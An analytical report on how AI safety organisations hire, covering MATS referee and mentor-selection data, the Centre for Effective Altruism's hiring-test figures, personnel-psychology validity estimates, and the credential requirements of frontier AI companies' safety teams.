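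This explains why employers want good information about candidates, but it doesn't show whether references provide it. The interviewees told MATS what they rely on, but MATS doesn't report that any of them had checked whether the people they hired on a recommendation did better than their other hires.

MATS chose the organisations based on its own understanding of the field, so it may have missed employers who hire in other ways. John Teichman alone conducted and analysed the interviews and wrote the report. He describes it as a synthesis of impressions and doesn't say how many of the 23 put references first. It also covers fewer policy employers than technical ones. MATS has an interest in the conclusion too, since a fellowship is one of the few ways for a newcomer to work closely with a respected researcher, and the report ends with an invitation to donate.

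Other surveys of employers partly agree. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also describes a shortage of senior researchers, but it takes much of its account from Teichman, so it is only weak confirmation. *AI safety is maturing* (2026) draws on eight interviews about operations, management and other non-research jobs. Four participants named a personal connection as the most common way of hiring, and all but one of the others implied it. They also complained that applicants now use language models to write applications, which makes it harder to tell whether someone can think clearly. If so, an applicant somebody already knows has a bigger advantage than before.

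Barnes (2025), in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, puts more weight on public work. The 38 leaders he and a colleague surveyed strongly advised job-seekers to publish projects and blog posts, so that employers could see what they can do. They also advised going to events and getting to know people. This doesn't really contradict the MATS interviews, because Barnes was collecting advice for job-seekers, who can decide to publish a project but not to have a well-known former colleague.

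### Referees in the MATS data

MATS's records allow a rough test of how much referees matter. Applicants for summer 2026 could name up to two referees, and mentors could read the references at the final stage. MATS had an AI model sort the referees by where they worked, and *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* compares those categories with which applicants MATS's streams ranked. Streams ranked 19.6% of applicants who had a referee from an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of those who didn't.

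MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* makes a similar comparison for 86 fellows from the previous cohort, using the average of their mentors' four ratings out of 10. The table combines the two analyses.

| Where the referee worked | Summer 2026 applicants with such a referee | Share ranked | Share ranked among all other applicants | Previous cohort's fellows with such a referee | Difference in mentors' rating |
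|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety organisation | 250 | 19.6% | 7.2% | 32 | +0.33 |
| Academic machine learning | 772 | 11.3% | 7.1% | 40 | −0.49 |
| Government or policy | 147 | 12.2% | 8.3% | 5 | −0.15 |
| Academic social science, humanities or policy | 223 | 10.3% | 8.4% | 10 | 0.00 |
| AI industry | 324 | 10.2% | 8.3% | 21 | −0.33 |
| Other academic science | 444 | 9.7% | 8.3% | 9 | +0.52 |
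| Other industry | 296 | 4.4% | 9.2% | 5 | −0.31 |

Part of the gap for AI safety referees comes from people who never completed the process. MATS has no referee on record for 412 applicants, and streams ranked only three of them. Without these 412, the 7.2% rises to 8.9%, still less than half of 19.6%.

The gap persists among the 791 finalists in the analysis. Those whom streams ranked were about 14 percentage points more likely than the others to have an AI safety referee (calculated from an AUC of 0.568). In the whole applicant pool, the difference is 16 points (26% against 10%). Central grading had already removed most applicants by the final stage, so the streams themselves seem to prefer applicants with these referees.

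MATS says that referees add little to what its other measures capture, but the model behind that claim includes only the number and type of referees, so it can't show how much they add to those measures.

The streams may have this preference because, for example, mentors trust the referee, or because they care only about the safety project that the referee and applicant worked on together, which would be on the CV anyway. Since we don't know what referees wrote or whether the mentor knew them, the data are only a loose test of what employers told MATS. The figures count a lukewarm reference from a stranger at an AI safety organisation but not high praise from a professor the mentor has known for years.

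A referee from the field was also far from essential. Of the 189 applicants whom streams ranked, 140 had no such referee, and four in five of all applicants who did have one went unranked.

### Whether a referee predicts performance

In the previous cohort, mentors rated fellows with an AI safety referee 0.33 points higher than other fellows. But two of the four ratings are for alignment with the programme's mission and knowledge of AI safety, and someone who has already worked in the field should do well on both. If these fellows scored two-thirds of a point higher on those two ratings alone, that would account for the whole difference, even if their research was no better.

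MATS also tested whether the referee helped predict mentors' ratings beyond the central reviewers' scores. Among 59 fellows, the scores alone explained 18.3% of the variation in mentors' ratings, and adding the referee left that figure unchanged to the first decimal place. One of the scores was for motivation to work on AI safety, which probably captured much of the same information. With so few fellows, though, the referee could still have a correlation of up to about 0.27 with mentors' ratings after allowing for the scores, which would explain about six more percentage points of the variation.

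MATS recommends labeling AI safety referees for the mentors who review finalists, because the label is easy to produce. The performance data don't support the recommendation, and MATS warns against giving the label too much weight. If the other scores already reflect an applicant's experience in the field, a mentor who also sees the label may count that experience twice, which would disadvantage applicants from outside the field.

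Fellows with a referee from academic machine learning were rated 0.49 points lower than other fellows. The data are too thin to show that professors' recommendations are useless or that academic training makes people worse at safety research. MATS doesn't publish how widely the ratings vary, but with groups of 40 and 46, the difference would be statistically significant only if the ratings' standard deviation were below about 1.15 points. For the lead held by fellows with AI safety referees to be significant, it would have to be below about 0.75. MATS also compared seven types of referee, so one of them could easily stand out by chance. The biggest difference in the table, for referees from other sciences, is based on nine fellows.

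The results for academic and AI safety referees may also be partly the same result, because each fellow could name only two referees. Someone who named two machine learning professors could not also name a researcher at a safety organisation. If newcomers tend to name professors, their lower ratings could reflect inexperience with AI safety.

If streams gave too much weight to a professor's recommendation, selection could have lowered the ratings of fellows with academic referees, as it may have done for good coders. Any extra weight on AI safety referees would have lowered those fellows' ratings in the same way, so the 0.33-point lead may understate how informative such a referee is. The lead may equally overstate this if mentors rate people from their own network more generously.

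### Advisers choose mentors, who choose fellows

MATS also relies on personal judgement to choose its mentors. Its staff can't be experts in every branch of AI safety, so they choose advisers who help select mentors, and the mentors select fellows. MATS calls this a "chain of trust" and has described how it worked for the winter 2024–25 programme.

For one MATS programme, 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for a total of 223 fellows, while MATS planned to take 80. Staff listed about 100 possible advisers and invited about 30 of them, of whom 12 accepted. The advisers came from non-profits, company safety teams, think tanks and grantmakers. They rated the prospective mentors from 1 to 10, stated their confidence in each rating and declared conflicts of interest. The median applicant was rated by four advisers, who mostly rated people in subjects they knew.

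MATS generally accepted applicants with an average rating of at least 7. It also accepted some with averages between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research, partly to counter possible biases among the advisers. For returning mentors, it considered ratings from their earlier fellows and from MATS's research managers, who had seen them at work.

This process brings in expertise that MATS's staff lack. An interpretability researcher can recognise a promising project in that field much better than a generalist can. Having several raters also reduces the effect of one adviser's dislike of an applicant.

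Averaging also favours research that most advisers already like. Suppose that four advisers chosen at random rate each applicant, and that advisers give an 8 if they believe in the applicant's line of research and a 4 if they don't. An applicant then needs at least three believers to average 7. If 60% of advisers believe in the research, the applicant has about a 48% chance of getting them. If 30% do, the chance falls to about 8%. The less popular applicant also has a 68% chance of averaging 5 or 6, in which case MATS's staff decide. Unpopular research therefore depends heavily on the staff's willingness to make exceptions. If its mentors aren't accepted, fellows who might have liked the research can't choose it.

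The results give little sign that advisers favoured their own subjects. Six of the 12 advisers worked on interpretability and six on control or red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Yet MATS accepted only seven of 24 applicants in interpretability, compared with 11 of 18 in oversight and control. It accepted six of 15 in its "agency" track, close to the overall rate of 44%, although only three advisers worked in related areas. That track includes mathematical work on how ideal agents behave. These figures don't fit well with Dan Hendrycks's complaint that influential people in the field push interpretability too hard. However, the interpretability mentors who were accepted received more fellows each than those in any other track. The numbers are small, and the applicants may have differed in quality.

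Shared assumptions about what good research looks like would be harder to detect, because advisers in different subjects can hold them. Transformer argues that AI safety researchers lost some of academia's strengths when they built a separate intellectual ecosystem. MATS chose its advisers for their experience in the AI safety community, so an outsider who rejected that community's assumptions would have had little say. MATS also accepted one mentor who expressed interest after it expected to have settled the numbers, because that person was "very prominent" in the field.

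MATS promised its advisers anonymity so that they would rate people honestly. A forum commenter objected that statistics about the advisers' fields and employers didn't let outsiders judge the process, and asked for names. MATS later named ten of the 12, including Neel Nanda, Adam Gleave and Marius Hobbhahn. It added that it had ignored advisers' ratings of themselves, which implies that some were also applying to be mentors. Publishing the names lets outsiders see whose opinions count, and keeping individual ratings private protects advisers who criticise a colleague.

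### What a trusted referee adds

A good referee has watched someone work for months and can describe how that person responds when an experiment fails. In *Some surprising hiring practices I follow*, a hiring manager and grantmaker in effective altruism prefers referees who have worked with both the applicant and the employer. The employer then has some idea of how good the referee is at the relevant skill and how effusive they usually are.

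A simple model shows how much knowing the referee can help an employer interpret a reference. Suppose a referee's rating is the sum of the applicant's quality, the referee's general generosity and a random error, and that these three vary independently and by the same amount. The rating then accounts for a third of the variation in quality. If the employer knows the referee well enough to subtract their generosity, the adjusted rating accounts for half.

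Bai and colleagues found that economics admissions committees gave more weight to referees who wrote several letters. In a small field, referees also expect to deal with the same employers again, which gives them a reason to be honest. They may also have a reason to soften their criticism if the applicant is friends with someone influential in the field.

The people who know most about an applicant often have a conflict of interest. A colleague from the same laboratory knows the applicant's work, but may also like the applicant and benefit if they win a grant. *Some surprising hiring practices I follow* recommends discounting such opinions rather than ignoring them. This seems sensible if the employer knows about the connection, but risky if nobody has declared it.

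SaferAI's *Building a high talent density organization*, written for the staff of a non-profit that works on AI risk, advises them, when seeking recommendations, to ask which researchers are best at identifying strategic questions and building a research agenda around them. It describes a request for "the best" risk researcher as too vague, and recommends asking in conversation because people answering an email don't stop to think of names.

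One commenter on the hiring-practices post reported that nearly all of their most successful hires came from following a well-designed process, and that the exceptions were people they had already worked with extensively. This supports the case for direct experience, though not for informal hiring in general. It is only one manager's recollection, but it matches what employers told MATS.

### Who can get a reference

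The shortage of senior researchers makes references both valuable and hard to get. A researcher who can supervise only three people can give a detailed reference to only a few each year. Students near an established safety group have a better chance of working with a senior researcher than equally able students elsewhere. A newcomer who needs a reference must first persuade a respected researcher to take them on, and that researcher may also want a reference.

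Employers can shut out strangers without being prejudiced against them, simply because they have too little evidence about them. Suppose an employer in the earlier model hires only people whose expected quality is at least one standard deviation above average. If quality follows a bell curve, about 79 of every 1,000 applicants with a familiar referee would qualify, compared with about 42 of every 1,000 with an unfamiliar one. If the employer had only a CV that accounted for 10% of the variation in quality, fewer than one in 1,000 would qualify, because such weak evidence could rarely raise an applicant's expected quality that far. About 159 people in each group of 1,000 actually meet the standard, so the employer would miss nearly all the good applicants without a referee.

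Employers who look for candidates through contacts make the problem worse. SaferAI recommends going through employees' networks and asking MATS and other programmes for shortlists. It also suggests asking someone to name the best person they know, then asking the person named the same question. SaferAI reports that this works well, but it measures success by the names and conversations it gets. The method also can't reach anyone whom nobody in the chain knows. *EA is too reliant on personal connections* argues that organisations themselves would benefit from relying less on contacts. It presents this as a weakly held view and draws mainly on personal experience of the part of effective altruism concerned with existential risk.

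Informal references can also harm the people they describe. The commenter who praised well-designed processes now turns down most requests for informal references and asks the hiring manager to get the candidate's consent. Some requests were about the commenter's own staff, who might not have wanted their manager to know they were looking for another job. A former employer may also have signed an agreement not to disparage someone. The referee then has to decline without giving a reason, and the person asking may wrongly take the refusal as criticism of the candidate.

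A candidate who doesn't know about a reference can't correct a mistake in it. In a field this small, several employers may also ask the same person, so one unfair opinion could keep a candidate out of several jobs. The employers might even take their matching impressions as independent confirmation. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports that one job-seeker said they held back criticism of hiring processes at organisations that also acted as referees. Employers who rely heavily on references may therefore hear less about their own mistakes.

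Nobody appears to have run a referral experiment in AI safety like those economists have run in other labour markets. An employer could start by recording what referees say before each hire and comparing it with the new employee's performance a year later. Most organisations in the field are so small that several would have to pool their records to learn much.

### Standardised mentor evaluations

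Some of the employers MATS interviewed wanted fellows to leave with a structured evaluation from their mentor, covering qualities such as research taste, speed of execution, communication and independence. These employers said ordinary academic recommendations were of little use because "every professor says their students are brilliant". A common form could help fellows whose mentors are not well known to employers, and would make mentors' comments easier to compare.

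MATS mentors provide references informally. In a MATS alumni survey, 21 of 123 respondents credited the programme with getting them a mentor's reference and 24 with professional connections. More named a stronger CV (30) or better research and technical skills (32). MATS wrote that alumni mentioned skills less often than networks and credentials, although skills come first in its own table. The survey was voluntary and probably attracted alumni who had done well, so it can't show how much a reference improves anyone's chances.

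Even with a common form, some mentors would rate more generously than others. In the same model, an employer who had seen a mentor's ratings of three fellows could partly correct for that generosity, which would raise the share of variation in quality that a rating explains from 33% to 40%, or to 46% with ratings of ten fellows. The median MATS fellow in winter 2024–25 worked with a mentor who had three fellows, so it could take several cohorts to learn much about one mentor's standards. Correcting for a mentor's average rating would also be unfair to fellows whose mentor attracts unusually good people, because the employer would mistake their quality for the mentor's generosity.

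Separate headings in a reference may not produce separate judgements, since the four ratings MATS already collects mostly reflect a single overall impression. Asking for an example under each heading, such as a decision the fellow made without help, would give employers more specific information than four similar numbers.

Mentors may also become as generous as the economics referees once they know employers will read their ratings. MATS could discourage this by publishing each mentor's range of ratings or asking mentors to rank their fellows, but ranking three excellent fellows would make the one ranked last look weak.

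The evaluations would help only people who had already won a place. They could make references more equal among fellows while widening the gap between fellows and everyone else, particularly if streams continue to favour applicants who already have a referee from the field. The interviewees also complained that three-month projects are often too short for mentors to distinguish independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. A better form wouldn't give mentors more time to do this.

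Some employers proposed four-week work trials purely for hiring, which they thought could let them assess four to five times as many candidates. A trial lets the employer work directly with someone who has no contacts in the field. But four weeks is even less time to judge independence, and candidates who can't leave a job for a month would still miss out.

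## Hiring tests and insider status at effective altruism organisations

Employers can use tests to judge applicants with whom they share no contacts. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a non-profit that supports effective altruism's local groups and conferences, hires this way and has published figures on which applicants succeed. These figures help to show whether insiders do better when everyone goes through the same hiring stages. They are relevant to AI safety because the effective altruism movement funds and staffs much of the field, although CEA isn't an AI safety organisation and none of the jobs it analysed were research posts.

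### Conferences, books and getting through the round

*Does participation in Effective Altruism predict success when applying to CEA?* (AK. and Ben West, 2022) analysed 492 applications for eight jobs, including community liaison, executive assistant and software engineer. Hiring managers first sifted the applications. Applicants who got through faced a screening interview, which 41% of participants passed, and a trial task, which 24% passed. The interview came before the task for four of the jobs and after it for the other four.

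The application form listed 11 ways of taking part in effective altruism, such as donating, leading a local group or reading the movement's forum. Applicants who had attended an EA Global conference or a similar retreat had 2.5 times the odds of passing the sift, 2.6 times for the interview and 2.3 times for the trial task. Those who had read one of three well-known books on the movement's ideas had 2.8 times the odds of passing the sift, but no significant advantage in the later stages.

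Each additional activity multiplied the odds of passing the interview by 1.21, so five more would multiply them by 2.6 and raise a 10% chance to about 22%.

AK. and West call the relationship noisy and advise managers not to filter strongly on it. But by their figures, a filter would have saved a lot of work. Their model for the trial task correctly classified 84% of the people who passed and 59% of those who didn't. A manager who used it on all 492 applications could have discarded about 264 of them and lost only ten of the 62 people who passed. The model would do less well on new applicants, because AK. and West tested it on the same people they used to build it. It would also repeat whatever preference for insiders the original managers had.

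CEA also reports that applicants with none of the 11 activities were significantly less likely to pass each stage, but this seems to misread the model. The figure it cites is the odds of passing for an applicant with none of the activities, which were 0.08 for the trial task, or about a 7% chance. The significance test compares that chance with 50%, not with other applicants' chances. Only 13% of all applicants passed the task, so almost any large group would have been significantly below 50%.

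Those odds suggest that insiders gain most of their advantage at the sift. The analysis counts anyone who never reached a stage as having failed it, so its results are cumulative. An applicant with no activities had about a 14% chance of passing the sift, and one who had only been to a conference had 29%. By the trial task, the chances were 7% and 15%. The conference-goer was about twice as likely to get through in both cases. If managers had let in weak applicants just because they had been to a conference, more of those applicants should have failed later, and that ratio should have fallen. It did not, so either the conference-goers were as good as the others who passed the sift, or the later assessors favoured them too.

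This comparison is rough, partly because CEA's figures for the sift are inconsistent. The table shows that 360 of 492 people passed, which is 73%, but gives the rate as 44%. A 73% pass rate is hard to reconcile with the model's low odds. The model may instead describe invitations to the screening interview, which 42% of applicants attended.

Coaching from 80,000 Hours brought no significant advantage. This surprised West. The charity is somewhat selective, so he expected managers to treat coaching as a sign of ability, even if it wasn't one. But people who get coaching probably also go to conferences and read the books, and the model estimates the effect of each activity with the others held constant. Applicants who claimed to have chosen a job or degree on the movement's principles had less than half the odds of passing the interview or the task. West suspects that newcomers make this claim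 readily, while long-standing members set themselves a higher standard.

Success in this analysis means passing CEA's assessment, not doing the job well afterwards. For several of these posts, knowing the community is also part of the job. For example, someone who supports university groups will start faster if they have been in one. An AI safety laboratory has less reason to look for community knowledge when hiring a software engineer.

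### Experience and famous employers

CEA looked separately at the 85 applicants for its engineering job. Of these, 48 passed the sift, and 45 of those passed the interview. Ten of the 45 did not take the trial task, and only eight of the 35 who took it passed. After a further on-site stage, CEA made three offers. The task therefore eliminated many more candidates than the interview, which CEA used mainly to let candidates ask questions.

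CEA used CVs and LinkedIn profiles to record each applicant's years of experience, highest degree, number of typing errors, and whether they had held a senior or managerial title or worked at a "FAANG" technology company (Facebook, Amazon, Apple, Netflix or Google). None of these significantly predicted who passed any stage. CEA concluded that traditional qualifications were almost uncorrelated with getting an offer.

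The data support fairly well the claim that years of experience made little difference to whether applicants passed the sift. Each extra year multiplied the odds of passing by 1.01, with a 95% interval from 0.95 to 1.08. But only seven applicants had worked at a FAANG company. Their odds of passing were 1.9 times those of other applicants, with an interval from 0.4 to 14.6, so CEA's managers could have strongly preferred famous employers or mildly distrusted them.

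The analysis doesn't cover university prestige, because CEA considered using university rankings but couldn't get them for enough candidates. In a discussion of CEA's other recruitment figures, a staff member mentioned that many applicants were students and that they came from prestigious universities. Applicants with little formal education sometimes succeeded in the engineering round, but the analysis can't show whether attending a famous university would have helped them.

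### What tests cost applicants

CEA estimated how long its hiring stages took applicants, using 12 vacancies from 2021 and early 2022, including one for a product manager. The table combines the number of applicants at each stage of the product manager round with CEA's central time estimate for that stage.

| Stage | People | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening interview | 28 | 0.5 | 14 |
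| Trial task | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Interview with the people operations team | 7 | 2 | 14 |
| Work trial | 2 | 20 | 40 |

Fifty-two people applied, and CEA hired one. Excluding the application form, the candidates spent about 88 hours in total on the process, nearly half of it in the two work trials. The unsuccessful finalist spent about three working days. CEA's upper estimate for a work trial is 40 hours, a full working week.

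Putting the short tests first keeps the average time per applicant low. Across CEA's main vacancies, people who reached at least the first stage could expect to spend 1.9 hours on the process. AI safety fellowships often ask for more time earlier in the process. The MATS coding assessment for January 2027 takes three to five hours, and Neel Nanda asks applicants to his stream for about 12 hours of research. If 100 people do Nanda's task, they spend about 1,200 hours in total, or two-thirds of a working year. They may learn whether they enjoy the research, but most won't get a place.

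A student can probably find 12 hours over a couple of weekends, but someone with a full-time job and small children may not be able to, however good they are. Paying candidates for a work trial replaces lost income, but an employed candidate still has to use up holiday, and one whose visa ties them to their employer may not be allowed to accept paid work elsewhere. Some of the ten engineers who dropped out before CEA's trial task may have lacked the time, or they may have found other jobs or lost interest.

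### What predicts performance in a job

CEA's figures stop at the job offer. Personnel psychologists have also studied how people perform after they are hired, usually by comparing a score from the hiring process with a supervisor's later rating of the person's work. In 1998, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published a widely cited summary of these correlations. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) revised most of them downwards. The last column gives the correlation that a method should exceed in about nine workplaces out of ten.

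| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Exceeded in about 90% of workplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |
| Ratings by colleagues | 0.49 | Not revised | |
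| Trial period in the job | 0.44 | Not revised | |
| Reference checks | 0.26 | Not revised | |
| Years of education | 0.10 | Not revised | |

In a structured interview, the employer asks everyone the same questions and scores the answers against a set standard. An employer who hired the top tenth of applicants by this method could expect them to perform about 0.74 standard deviations better than the average applicant. The gain would be 0.33 if the employer chose people by unstructured interview, and 0.12 if it chose them by years of experience. An AI safety organisation that interviews candidates informally could probably improve its hiring by writing down its questions and a marking scheme.

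The low figure for experience fits CEA's engineering round. But this measure counts ten years in a job the same as ten years of leading good research projects, so the figure doesn't mean that AI safety employers are wrong to want senior researchers.

In 23 interviews with MATS, AI safety employers said they put most trust in having worked with a candidate or hearing from a respected colleague who had. The table supports some of this. Colleagues' ratings and trial periods, the two measures closest to working with someone, have high correlations, though both estimates are old and a revision might well lower them. Ordinary reference checks, at 0.26, do worse than structured interviews, but they include references from people the employer has never heard of, so a trusted colleague's opinion may be more predictive than that figure suggests. *Reference Checking*, guidance from the US government's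 personnel office (OPM), recommends asking about every applicant in the same way and scoring the answers, which it says can make references much more useful.

Supervisors' ratings of performance in ordinary jobs also measure something somewhat different from research quality. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) write in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* that work samples and job knowledge tests don't generally suit entry-level jobs in which people learn the skills after they start. Many fellowships are meant to work this way. A test also has to resemble the work. Doing well on MATS's old coding test helped applicants get in but didn't predict how mentors rated them.

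### The dispute over the revised figures

The revision depends mostly on range restriction, which psychologists correct for by estimating how much more scores vary among applicants than among the people hired. The 1998 figure for structured interviews began as an observed correlation of 0.28. Correcting for inconsistency in supervisors' ratings raised it to 0.37, and correcting for range restriction then raised it to 0.51. According to Sackett and colleagues, the analysts knew how much scores varied among applicants in only 14 of their 245 interview studies, but they applied the same correction to all 245.

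Those few studies were probably unusual, because the employers had tested applicants. About 80% of studies in this literature test people who already have the job and were hired by some other method. Suppose an employer hires the top 10% of applicants. If it ranks them by interview score, the spread of interview scores among those hired is about 41% of the spread among applicants. If it uses another measure that correlates 0.5 with interview score, the figure is about 89%, so the correlation between interview scores and job performance needs hardly any correction. Sackett and colleagues therefore leave the correction out when they have no good estimate of it.

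In *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023) object that missing data on applicants doesn't mean there was no restriction. They write that the spread of cognitive test scores among employees averages only about 70% of the spread among applicants. They would rather estimate the applicants' spread from national data on applicants, adjusted downwards because the people who apply for any one job vary less. They also cite older reviews in which studies of applicants and studies of employees found similar correlations, which suggests similar restriction in both.

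In *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues point out that one of those reviews separated the studies by whether the employer had used the test to hire. The average correlation was 0.26 where the employer had and 0.34 in studies of existing employees. This difference would be expected if using a test to hire restricts the range of scores more, and it is a good reason not to apply the same correction to every study. They accept corrections where the necessary data exist.

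Leaving out the correction probably makes the revised figures slightly too low. In a separate calculation, Sackett and colleagues applied the largest average correction they considered plausible for studies of existing employees. It raised the figure for structured interviews from 0.42 to 0.45, for work samples from 0.33 to 0.36 and for experience from 0.07 to 0.08. The argument matters most for cognitive tests, for which the 2023 article cites a newer estimate of only 0.23. An AI safety employer choosing between a structured interview and a count of years on a CV would make the same choice using either side's figures.

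Oh and colleagues raise the further problem that the usual corrections don't directly apply when employers select in several rounds, as they increasingly do. This does affect AI safety, since CEA and MATS both select this way.

### Whether to test strangers or hire acquaintances

Many people in the field defend hiring through contacts by saying that the field lacks the capacity to vet strangers. Senior researchers who assess unknown applicants' work samples have less time for research or supervision. The usual reply is that a short early test takes little effort and finds good people whom nobody in the network knows.

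The disagreement depends partly on how many strangers an employer can test, as well as on how accurate the test is. In an invented example, an employer can choose among ten acquaintances, using colleagues' ratings that correlate 0.49 with performance, or among strangers, using a work sample that correlates 0.33. If the two groups are equally good on average, the best-rated acquaintance should perform about 0.75 standard deviations above average. The employer would have to test about 55 strangers to do as well. With 200 strangers, the top scorer should perform about 0.91 standard deviations above average.

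At ten minutes each, marking 55 tests takes about nine hours and marking 200 takes 33. Spending 33 hours is a lot for a team of five, but not for an organisation that expects to keep the hire for years. If the acquaintances average just 0.2 standard deviations above the strangers to begin with, hiring an acquaintance is better than testing even 200 strangers. The employer could give the acquaintances the same test to find out whether they are better.

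Recent accounts from the field support the claim that vetting capacity is short. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, which reviews about three years of writing on hiring, reports that some fellowships get thousands of applications per cohort and that reviewers have very little time for each. According to the review, programmes probably lose many promising people for fairly random reasons. It describes personal connections as the most promising way in for generalists, who do operations and similar work, because most fellowships select for research skills.

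But the review also contains evidence that vetting isn't the only problem. Many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, and generalist vacancies seem to attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the organisation's expectations. Employers may be overlooking suitable strangers among these applicants, or few of them may be suitable, in which case better tests would mostly confirm the rejections. The employers Barnes surveyed in 2025 advised job-seekers to publish projects, which suggests they are willing to judge strangers by work they have already done unpaid.

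Some employers narrow the pool of candidates before anyone takes a test. Nesic Skuratova (2024) argues in *Hiring non-EA Talent* that asking candidates to know effective altruism's ideas, or to show commitment to them, shrinks an already scarce supply of talent. CEA's experience suggests that outsiders are easy to reach. Its earlier search for a product manager drew 52 applications, and a later one, which non-EA job boards picked up, drew 113. The staff member who reported this said that CEA's standard had barely changed. The later search also left CEA with more than twice as many people to assess for a single job, a burden that worries defenders of hiring through contacts.

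Early tests can also exclude people for reasons unrelated to their contacts. In the mostly American data that Sackett and colleagues compiled, Black candidates scored on average 0.67 standard deviations below white candidates on work samples, but only 0.23 below on structured interviews. If a cut-off let through 10% of white applicants, about 2.5% of Black applicants would pass with the larger gap and about 6.5% with the smaller. Structured interviews take more staff time, so the quickest way to open hiring to applicants without contacts may not be the fairest.

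Organisations could save some of this effort by sharing information about strong applicants. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that programmes invite one another's near-misses straight to the second round, or keep a common database of strong applicants who agree to be listed. CEA does something similar within its own hiring by letting people register interest in a type of job before it is actively recruiting. When it opened a full search for a product manager, it contacted those who had registered and moved the ones still interested into the round. A shared list would give a stranger who did well on one test a second chance without another 12 hours of unpaid work, but it would not help someone the first programme had wrongly rejected at the sift.

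## Entry to the safety teams of frontier AI companies

Frontier AI companies can vet strangers more thoroughly than a small non-profit can, because they have recruiters and can afford to pay people to do research for months before deciding whether to hire them. Anthropic and OpenAI tell fellowship applicants that research ability matters more than credentials, and Google DeepMind's safety team says it isn't looking for one type of person. The companies' job adverts mostly support this when it comes to degrees, but in several of them the companies ask for experience that few employers can provide.

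### Degrees, experience and beliefs

Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026) lists "formal certifications or education credentials" among the things candidates do not need, but it also sets a minimum of a bachelor's degree or an equivalent mix of education, training and experience. Anthropic also wants significant engineering experience, some empirical AI research and some familiarity with technical AI safety. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment* calls for a "PhD or equivalent experience in research" and strong engineering skills. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) requires a bachelor's degree or equivalent practical experience, plus three years in software development, machine learning engineering or research.

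Requirements also vary within each company. Anthropic wanted a master's degree or PhD, or equivalent experience, for a job finetuning models to behave better. Google DeepMind has advertised for an alignment research scientist with a PhD or equivalent practical experience, but at least one of its other safety posts required a PhD and a strong record of publishing at the top machine learning conferences.

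Employers who don't require a degree may still rely on credentials, because a past employer is a credential too. For a role reducing risks from its most advanced models, OpenAI asked for at least two years in AI safety and four in research engineering. For a role researching misalignment, it asked for at least four years in red-teaming, security research or similar work. Only about 300 people did technical AI safety research in 2022, according to the same headcount as the 2025 estimate, so very few applicants can have four years in the field. Counting security research makes the pool much larger, but mostly by adding people whom another employer has already trained.

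The companies also want people who share their concerns. Google DeepMind lists "mission alignment" first among the qualities it wants in its safety team. The team's members believe that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches human abilities, might come soon and could threaten humanity's existence. Because mission alignment is hard to judge from a CV, the team strongly encourages applicants to write a short note, and tells those whose past jobs were unrelated to extreme AI risks to explain why they want to change fields. In its misalignment advert, OpenAI seeks people who already think about these problems "night and day". Anthropic asks only, in its alignment advert, that candidates care about the impacts of AI.

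A written note is probably fairer than the interview questions about events and programmes that some people on the hiring side have described, because newcomers can explain their reasons without having been to the right conferences. But someone who reads the same forums as the team will find it easier to write a convincing note. Google DeepMind justifies the requirement by saying that people who share a mission coordinate better, which is plausible. It gives no evidence that they also do better research, and the requirement could exclude a skilled researcher who expects AGI to take decades.

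### Whom the companies hire

According to Anthropic's *Shape how AI meets the world*, about half of the company's technical staff have PhDs, about half had no previous experience of machine learning, and some employees never went to college. These figures cover all technical staff, so those for the safety teams could be quite different.

In December 2025, the recruitment firm discovr used LinkedIn data to find that 46% of 61 Anthropic engineers had PhDs, which is similar to Anthropic's own figure. This is only weak confirmation, because discovr's report, *Anthropic London Research Engineering Talent Map*, doesn't explain how the firm chose the 61, not all of them were safety staff, and the report also advertises the firm's services.

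Even an exact count of PhDs among staff wouldn't show how much a PhD helps an applicant, because that also depends on how many applicants have one. Suppose half of the people Anthropic hires have doctorates. If 28% of its applicants have them, the same share as in one recent MATS cohort, then applicants with a doctorate are about 2.6 times as likely to be hired as those without. If half of its applicants have them, the two groups are equally likely to be hired. Even a higher hiring rate wouldn't prove that Anthropic values the degree itself, since people with doctorates usually also have years of research experience.

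Google was the most common previous employer in discovr's sample, with nine people. Meta and MATS had five each, and OpenAI, Amazon and Stripe had four each. Meta has tens of thousands of employees, while MATS had only a few hundred alumni, so a MATS fellow seems to have had a much better chance of ending up at Anthropic than a typical Meta engineer. MATS fellows were probably also much more likely to want to work there. The report also says that Anthropic's team draws disproportionately from Berkeley, Stanford and MIT, but it gives no numbers for them.

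Alumni records don't help much. In a MATS survey of former fellows, the share working at an AI safety organisation was at least 83% in every cohort, while the share at a frontier company ranged from 50% to 100%. Either the two categories overlap heavily or the answers were miscoded. There seems to be no systematic count of safety researchers' backgrounds at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, only individual cases. Jan Leike, a well-known safety researcher, left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024 (Fortune, 2025). Google DeepMind says many of its safety team's alumni now work at Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute. Frontier companies are evidently willing to hire people who have worked at the others, but a few well-known moves can't show how large an advantage that experience is.

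### The Anthropic and OpenAI fellowships

Anthropic announced the Anthropic Fellows Program as a pilot in which 10 to 15 people would spend six months on safety research, starting in March 2025. It hoped that each fellow would be first author, or joint first author, of a paper. The programme now lasts four months. Anthropic reports that more than 200 fellows have taken part, that over 65% have published work from their fellowship, and that over 35% of past fellows joined the company full time to work on safety. Applicants don't need a PhD, earlier machine learning experience or published papers.

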